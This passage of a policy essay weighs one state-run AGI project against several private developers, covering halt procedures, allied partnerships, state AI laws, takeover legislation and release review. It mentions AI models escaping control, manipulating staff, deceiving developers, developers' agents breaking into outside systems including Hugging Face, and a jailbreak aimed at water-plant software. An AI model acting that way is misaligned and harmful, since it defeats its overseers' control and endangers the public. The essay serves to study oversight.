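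The calculation favours a merger less if the risks aren't independent. If all five developers used the same methods and would fail in the same circumstances, the combined risk would still be about 5%. Several developers might also try different safety methods, one of which might work. If one developer's model escaped, the others might help to contain it using comparable AI, which nobody outside a single project would have. These arguments against a merger are weaker if an escaped model could do irreversible damage before anyone reacted.

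One project is also much easier to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a government project could set one danger threshold and stop there, without worrying that a less careful American company would carry on. Private developers do worry about this. Anthropic's safety policy already let it weaken its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it, and in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported.

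A law could order every company to stop at the same time, but officials would have to notice the danger, write the order and check that everyone obeyed. With a single state-led project, they could send one instruction. This is an advantage in an emergency that lasts days, but over months the advantage depends on whether the government wants to stop.

A government project might also be more legitimate. Belfield argues that AI could change society so much that it requires democratic consent, which a company can't supply. But a project doesn't have consent merely because elected officials run it. The Manhattan Project hid its spending from Congress, the vice president and the cabinet. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. If Congress openly set limits on private developers, their work might have more democratic support than a secret state project would.

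### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make a centralised project safer if there is one, and proposes seven safeguards, based partly on interviews with experts. The most detailed concern how to stop a training run:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can demand a halt, however junior they are.
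2. They tell a designated colleague, who stops the run. Senior staff take turns at this job and stay away from the model while they do it, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
3. Within about an hour, the person who demanded the halt explains it to the teams that monitor risk and compliance.
4. If the danger looks credible, the board and a senior official hear about it within a few more hours. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the approval it needs.
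5. Work resumes only if the technical team convinces the board that it is safe.

Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line stop the line. A saboteur could abuse such a rule in an AI project, but would need senior support to keep the project stopped for long.

The board would also have to approve each new stage of a model's development by more than a simple majority. These stages include the start of training, the first use of the model inside the project, and any expansion of its access to data or computers. At each stage, the burden would be on the technical team to show that the next step is safe by presenting a structured argument with evidence, called a safety case.

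Other safeguards are meant to keep information reliable. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and another would manage it, so that people who wanted to continue wouldn't be judging the risk of their own work. A separate intelligence office would track China's progress, because the project's builders would be tempted to exaggerate it. Employees could dispute a safety decision anonymously through a representative. Congress would need to strengthen protection for whistleblowers, since current law covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a model that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

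Under the remaining proposals, the project would limit how much AI could accelerate its own research, because work that went 30 times faster might need 30 times as much human review. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow down.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules would delay AGI, since nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much smarter than people. A government that centralised to beat China would be under great pressure to lower the standard, so she would have Congress give the board legal authority to resist. The president could order an immediate halt, but the board would decide whether to resume.

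Much would then depend on the board's independence. Her models for the board include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025 without giving a cause. If a president could dismiss members of an AGI board in the same way, he could replace them until the board agreed with him.

She also largely excludes the concentration of power from her proposals, though she lists an internal coup among the emergencies to plan for and suggests responding by shutting the project down or sending in the military. Those measures might stop a rogue director, but they wouldn't stop a president who commands the military. Her safeguards therefore protect better against accidents than against the concentration of power, the danger that worries Hadshar and Davidson most.

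### Sharing the project with allies

If one country's control is the problem, several countries could run the project together. People usually call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. Belfield likes the idea of sharing costs but thinks the comparison is misleading, since CERN's research has little military use. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies, like the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a third model, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

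| | Who votes | Who pays | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Each member state has one vote | Members, according to national income | Any member, after giving notice. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Members, according to how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% | Members invested capital, paid for use and received returns | Any member, after giving notice |
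| Allied AI partnership | Probably nobody. Washington would decide after consulting the others | Governments, companies and private investors | Allies and companies could withdraw their money, chips and staff, but the data centres would stay in the United States |

Intelsat gave the United States control but didn't let it ignore the other members. The US share of the votes could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without US support. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For certain matters, such as budgets and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

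The United States got this arrangement just two years after Congress called for a global system, by negotiating with a few allies and promising to revise the terms later. The revised terms took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40%. The United States could accept less influence later because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build. It might be less willing to do so with AGI. If the project succeeded, the United States could be far more powerful at the end of the first agreement than at the beginning, and would have little reason to renegotiate.

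Allies have more to bargain with over AI than they did over satellites, which the United States could build without foreign technology. American AI developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on the Dutch machines that make them. This dependence should get allies better terms at the start, but their threat to leave becomes weaker once the data centres are full of chips and the model exists. They could refuse to supply the next generation of chips, but the United States would still have the model.

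Belfield ranks a private project, an American one and an allied one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. The American project comes first for security, and the private project for feasibility. Adding up the ranks puts the allied project well ahead of the other two, which tie. But the rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the total gives feasibility the same weight as each of the other six qualities, even though a project can't have any of them unless it starts.

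His best argument for including allies is that a president could hardly plan a surprise attack on China in secret if several governments knew what the project was doing. A coup would also be hard to plan in secret. British or Japanese experts could inspect the model for hidden loyalties, and an American president would find it hard to dismiss them. The agreement would have to give them real access, which is more than the consultation Belfield expects.

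### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralising AI development in one project would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power so much. They expect the race with China to intensify, and think governments could get most of a merger's benefits by regulating and protecting several developers.

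They list several ways they could be wrong. It may be impossible to secure more than one project. Regulation may fail to restrain competing companies, or China may have too few chips to respond to a merger. They also haven't seen a convincing plan for a single project whose checks would still hold after it succeeded, but someone may design one.

The choice between one project and several depends largely on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who put it at 50% would care more about stopping quickly and less about who held power afterwards, but might still oppose a merger if it made China race harder.

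They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. Both need a competent government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies. A merger is therefore a poor remedy for weak regulation. A government that can't write and enforce a sensible safety rule for five companies is unlikely to run a safe project of its own, and a merger would make its mistakes harder for outsiders to see.

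The incidents of 2026 strengthen both sides. The break-ins by two private developers' agents fit the argument for a single project, that each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. OpenAI paused training afterwards, so competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but it stopped only its own work. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, which supports having several private projects.

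Outsiders also helped expose the largest attack, and Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI. If the agents had belonged to a classified government project, Hugging Face could still have reported the break-in, but it might never have learned who was responsible.

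## Rules that work under private and state control

Nobody knows who will control the frontier developers in 2030, so the best laws to pass now are ones that would still be useful after a takeover. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson, who couldn't decide whether a merger would be good, also favour measures that help whether one project builds AGI or several do. Most existing AI laws would fail this test because they give duties to companies, and many of those duties would disappear if the government took over the work.

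### Where existing laws stop

California, New York and Illinois all regulate frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers sell their models in every state. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first law to require independent audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

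The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, starting in 2028. Every year an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed the plan. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

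If the federal government moved Anthropic's researchers and models into a new agency in 2029, none of these duties would apply to the agency. The Act covers only a "person" who trains a frontier model, which it defines as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". Developers have to file a new disclosure when a model changes owner, but an agency that acquired the model wouldn't have to file one.

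New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same gap. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor has signed the final version. The bill text (New York State Assembly, 2026) uses the same definition of a person and exempts academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helps to fund. Empire AI is far too small to train a frontier model, but the exemption shows how easily legislators excuse a public project.

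If the government left a company in private hands and directed it by contract, the company would still be a person under both laws. But both exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. This is understandable, since a developer shouldn't have to tell Illinois what might happen if the air force uses its model to plan a raid. The word "lawful" is meant to limit this exclusion, but few companies would want to announce that they expect the government to break the law. Companies can also redact whatever national security requires, so their public reports will contain less as they work more closely with the government.

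States can't close this gap themselves, because they can't regulate the federal government without its consent. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland couldn't require a mail truck driver to get a state driving licence. But Congress can give that consent. In April 1992 the Court ruled that Ohio couldn't fine the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium plant, and within six months Congress changed hazardous waste law to let states fine federal sites.

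The president can still exempt a site from the waste law for a year at a time, but has to tell Congress. Since 1995 presidents have repeatedly signed public exemptions for an air force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51. An AI law could similarly cover federal projects by default and let the president exempt one only by name and only for a year.

The European Union's AI Act depends much less on who owns the developer. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) shows that the Act's definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body", so a state-owned developer that sold a chatbot to Europeans would have much the same duties as OpenAI. The Act does make an exception based on purpose. Under the original 2024 wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, it doesn't apply to systems sold or used, whether by a company or a government, "exclusively for military, defence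 or national security purposes".

Under the explanatory passage in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, the Act covers a system on sale to civilians but not an army's use of that same system. A European government that took over a developer for security reasons could therefore keep the developer's best model for soldiers and spies, and the Act wouldn't restrict what they did with it.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the Act covers public security but not national security, and that the two are hard to distinguish. Police who use AI to look for a terrorist cell could claim to be protecting either. The EU's highest court has read such exclusions narrowly. In 2020 it ruled that EU privacy law still applied when Britain made phone companies pass data to its intelligence agencies. If the court took the same view of AI, a government that gave orders to private developers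 might be subject to more EU law than one that ran its own laboratory.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because developers update their models almost weekly and any threshold based on training compute soon covers the wrong models. He is right about thresholds, but a rule that applies to a company stops working if the government moves the company's work elsewhere. A more durable law would apply the same rules to anyone who trains or runs a sufficiently capable model, including a federal agency.

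### Eight rules

The table compares eight rules by whether they work on private firms, whether they would bind a state-run project, and whether they make a rushed takeover more or less likely. Each rule is assessed as if Congress had written it to cover federal projects.

| Rule | Works on private firms? | Binds a state-run project? | Effect on a rushed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability reporting | Yes, if the law also requires the tests | Only if reports go to someone outside the project | Could go either way: less surprise, but more alarm |
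| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, if Congress appoints auditors with clearances | Less likely |
| Release review with deadlines and appeal | Yes, for products but not internal use | Barely, because both sides answer to the president | Less likely |
| Security standards | Yes, at great expense | Yes | Less likely |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Weakly, because of secrecy laws | Little effect |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Yes | Partly, if they are in a statute | Slightly less likely |
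| Limits on exclusive access | Partly | In principle, but they are hard to enforce | Less likely |
| Firewall around a public stake | Yes | No, since there is no separate stake left | Slightly less likely |

Capability reporting is the rule most likely to backfire, because owners who fear a government takeover have a reason not to look for dangers. It would help if every developer filed on the same day each quarter, because officials could compare the reports and a company that admitted to a dangerous capability wouldn't look like the only one that had it. Congress could also decide in advance how the government will respond, so that a bad result leads to tighter security and a delay instead of a panic.

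Reporting laws also have to cover the right incidents. Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but this probably wouldn't have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below the law's threshold of $1 billion. The law does cover models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

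A secret state project is hard to audit, but Congress already has an office that regularly examines classified weapons programmes, the Government Accountability Office. The president can't dismiss its head on his own, as he can the inspectors general who work inside departments. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

In 1988 Congress also created an independent board to check safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. The board can inspect secret sites and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it can't close a plant. A similar board for AI could report that a project had ignored a warning while keeping secret how its model worked. Good audits of private developers would also make a rushed takeover less likely, since officials who trust the auditors have less reason to send in their own people.

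Security standards do best in the table because they would weaken one of the main arguments for a takeover, that companies can't protect their weights. The government needs the standards too. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had stolen the records of more than 20 million people from its personnel office, including the background checks of people with security clearances. But the standards could also make a takeover easier. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels of security, and agencies that protect a company's weights will know where they are kept.

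A whistleblower in a government project would have much less protection than one at a company. The engrossed text of Illinois SB 315 forbids a developer from punishing safety staff who warn the state or a federal authority about a serious danger. An employee of a classified federal project who gave Illinois the same warning could go to prison. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to Congress, but officials can obstruct this. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. An AI law could let employees with clearances go directly to a congressional committee.

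A government can publish rules for a model's behaviour even if the model is secret. The Pentagon, for example, has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. But it can change or waive its own policy, so a rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would need to be in a statute, and people outside the chain of command would need to test for compliance. If private developers publish their rules, officials can see any conflict with their plans before they sign a contract, and are less likely to discover in the middle of a war that a model they depend on won't do something.

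Limits on exclusive access would stop anyone from using a model far better than everyone else's for long without outside scrutiny. The law could require a developer that has used a new model internally for 30 days to give independent evaluators secure access to it. It couldn't simply require a public release, because some models are too dangerous for that. A state project would have to give access to Congress, the courts and its auditors. Officials would then have less reason to fear a company's secret model, and a president would gain less by seizing one.

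This rule matters most under state control, but it is also hardest to enforce there, because outsiders can't ask for a model they don't know exists. Belfield describes a technique that might help. Auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn nothing about the computation, so in principle the technique could work in a classified data centre, if the government let them in.

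The firewall is useful only while the state is a part-owner. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that managers of a public fund with a large stake in Nvidia would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor, and notes that Norway's fund doesn't seem to have made oil companies greener. Kalash's separate fund with restricted votes would reduce this problem. After a full takeover, there would be no shares to separate from the regulator, so the regulator itself would have to be independent of the people running the project.

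### The nationalization clause

The Cairo Review noticed the words "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, but they go back at least to US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced that bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, on 29 September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it was still in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

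The bill would set up an Energy Department programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". It would consider nationalisation as one option, but the bill wouldn't authorise a takeover. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

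Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the nationalization clause perhaps the most controversial part of the bill, and reports that the sponsors see planning for extreme scenarios as an advantage. The sponsors have a point, because if superintelligence is possible, it would be irresponsible if nobody in government had thought about what to do.

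The bill's problems are in its definitions. Its definition of a loss of control includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when someone asks for 200. A definition that broad may be harmless for collecting data but would be useless for deciding when to take over a company. The definition of superintelligence is narrower, but it depends on whether an AI might "potentially" be able to change itself in ways that could "plausibly" escape human control, so officials could argue either way about almost any capable model.

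The Energy Department could also demand a developer's model weights, and the bill doesn't restrict what else the department may do with them. The department already oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission, so it is an obvious choice to run a state AI project. It might therefore hold copies of every leading model, write the options for nationalization, and then run the nationalized project.

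A state project would probably not be subject to the tests. The bill applies to any "person" who develops an advanced system but doesn't define "person", and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that the word normally doesn't include the government when used in a federal law. The bill's ban on deployment also covers only models that leave the developer's custody, so an agency could use a model internally for years.

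MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) finds only small problems with the bill and welcomes it as a foundation for managing catastrophic risks. The bill could be that foundation as a testing programme, but it is too vague to restrain anyone in a takeover. A better bill would have someone who wouldn't run the project, such as an independent commission, write the options for a takeover.

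### What an advance takeover law would need

A law that prepared for a takeover properly would need at least five things.

1. **A trigger.** Two independent bodies would have to find that a model poses a specific, extreme danger, and that milder measures have failed or would be too slow. The findings should concern what the model can do, because a threshold based on compute would soon be out of date.
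2. **A vote of Congress.** The president could freeze a model for, say, 21 days, after which the freeze would end unless Congress approved a takeover.
3. **Judicial review.** A court would have to rule before officials copied any weights, because nobody can reliably check afterwards that they have deleted them. During the freeze the developer would keep the weights under guard, and neither side could run the model except to test it.
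4. **An end date.** The takeover would expire after perhaps a year unless Congress renewed it. The law should also settle who gets the models that the company's staff train under government control, since the owners would otherwise get back a company whose best work belonged to the state.
5. **Compensation.** The law should fix a method for setting the price before anyone knows which company it will apply to.

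The vote has to be on approving the takeover, because a right to cancel it would have very little effect. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of provision was unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

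Opponents of an advance law worry that if the government has the power to take over AI companies, it will use it. In his essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer notes that people called for nationalization after both the launch of ChatGPT and Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Those calls would have been easier to act on if a legal procedure had been ready. An official who wants to take over a company now has to justify such an unusual step, but with a statute she would only have to show that the conditions were met.

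The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports this worry. When Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers over the companies in July 2008, he said if people know you have a bazooka, you may not have to take it out. The government used the powers within two months, though the companies were so weak that it might well have intervened anyway.

The best evidence on the other side is a law that Congress passed two years later. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the government take over and wind up a failing financial company whose collapse would endanger the whole system. For most companies, two-thirds of the boards of both the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have to recommend it, and the treasury secretary has to agree after consulting the president. If the company objects, the government must go to court. The takeover has to end within five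 years. In the law's first 15 years the government never used this power, even when several large banks failed in 2023. (Those banks were covered by an older procedure, which made the new one less necessary.)

The Dodd-Frank procedure also shows how a formal safeguard can offer little real protection. The judge has 24 hours to rule and can consider only two narrow questions, and if she misses the deadline, the government wins automatically. In that time, an AI company's lawyers could hardly explain what a model does, let alone find an expert with a security clearance to dispute the government's tests.

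Two financial laws can't settle whether creating a power in advance makes governments more likely to use it, but they suggest that the power's design matters. Governments seem less tempted to use a power that requires several independent bodies to agree than one that an agency can use alone.

Even without an advance law, a president could take over a developer by interpreting old statutes broadly, or use export controls and contracts to get most of what a takeover would give him. An advance law that only added a new power to these would make things worse. It should also forbid the government from using its other powers to take control of a developer without following the procedure it sets. Congress would find "taking control" hard to define, since many ordinary regulations affect how a company is run. It could start with the clearest cases, such as replacing a developer's directors, copying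 its weights without consent or ordering it to train a particular model.

Investors might welcome such a law. In the earlier made-up example, the threat of a takeover cut a company's value to its owners from 100 to 85. If the law guaranteed 90% compensation, the company would be worth at least 90 to them even if a takeover were certain. Founders who care more about control than money would still object.

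### One release, three procedures

Most disputes between developers and officials will be about a single release and won't come close to a takeover. How the government handles these disputes will affect whether it later decides it needs more drastic measures.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. In February, testers at a government agency find a jailbreak that gets the model to help attack the control software of a water plant. The developer cuts the jailbreak's success rate from one in three attempts to one in 50. It argues that the remaining risk is small and that utilities need the model to find flaws in their own software. The agency replies that an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The developer answers that it would block the account long before the fiftieth attempt.

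Both sides have a reasonable argument, and the outcome depends heavily on the procedure.

| | Improvised order | Voluntary early access | Statutory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Whichever officials get involved | The developer | A board separate from the testers |
| On what evidence | Possibly secret, and perhaps from a competitor | Classified tests, which officials may not share in full | A written objection, with secret parts open to lawyers with clearances |
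| How fast | Days to stop a release, with no deadline for lifting the order | About 30 days of access before release | 30 days, with one extension of 15 |
| Who can appeal | The developer, slowly and on narrow grounds | Nobody, since there is no official decision | The developer, or a public body that thinks the board was too lenient |

#### An improvised order

The agency calls the Commerce Department, which restricts exports of the model, and the developer withdraws it everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer doesn't know exactly which officials made the decision or what would change their minds. It might learn that the agency was worried about repeated attempts and offer to block accounts after the third attempt, or it might spend two weeks fixing the wrong problem.

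This procedure is fast, which would matter a lot if the danger were real. It is also the easiest to abuse, because an official who disliked the company could give the same vague explanation as one who had found a serious flaw, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

#### Voluntary early access

Under a scheme like the one in the June 2026 order, the developer gives officials the model a month before release. The testers tell the developer about the jailbreak, and the two sides discuss the fix. The developer is better informed than it would be under an improvised order, and it may agree to delay the release for a week. If it disagrees, it can still release the model on 1 March.

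A cautious company that fears an export restriction may accept conditions that nobody outside the negotiations will know about. A braver or more reckless company might ignore the same threat. A voluntary scheme therefore restrains cautious developers most, although the others need restraint more.

#### A statutory review

Under the law, the board can block a release only if there is substantial evidence that it would add significantly to the risk of a catastrophe, compared with models that people can already get. The agency must therefore answer whether an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model, a question it could otherwise avoid.

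Belfield suggests that regulators could also ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training before they authorise a release. In this case, the board might allow release to utilities and other verified customers on 1 March, and to everyone else once the developer had shown that it could block attackers after a few attempts. If the developer appealed, a federal court would have three weeks to hear the case, with help from a technical expert.

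The law also has to specify what happens if the board misses its deadline. When large American companies want to merge, they notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead, and to block it they normally have to persuade a judge. A company can't sell a new drug, however, until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The merger rule would suit most AI models. The drug rule would be safer for a model that its developer puts in the highest category of danger, but it would give developers a reason to rate their models lower, so outside auditors would have to check the rating.

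If only developers could appeal a review board's decisions, the board would slowly become more lenient, because courts would correct it when it was too strict but never when it was too lax. Letting a public body such as a state attorney general challenge approvals would reduce this bias. But it would also give opponents of AI a way to delay releases, so the challenger should have to meet the same standard of evidence.

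Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create a federal gatekeeper with almost none of these protections. It requires only that developers take part in the Energy Department's programme and give the department whatever information it needs, although Reason (2025) described it as requiring the department's "testing and approval". The bill sets no standard for a safe release, no deadline and no procedure for appeal. An official who wanted to block a model could keep asking for more information, but the bill gives officials no clear power to stop a release even if they find a real danger. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is only about 1% of Anthropic's recent daily revenue.

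If the developer in this example were part of the government, even the statutory review would do little. The project's director and the head of the testing agency would both answer to the president, who could settle their dispute, and American courts rarely hear disputes between two parts of the executive branch. The project could also use the model without releasing it, so there might be no release to review. To cover a state project, the review would have to begin when the project first used a model for real work, and the board would have to send its objections to Congress as well as to the president.
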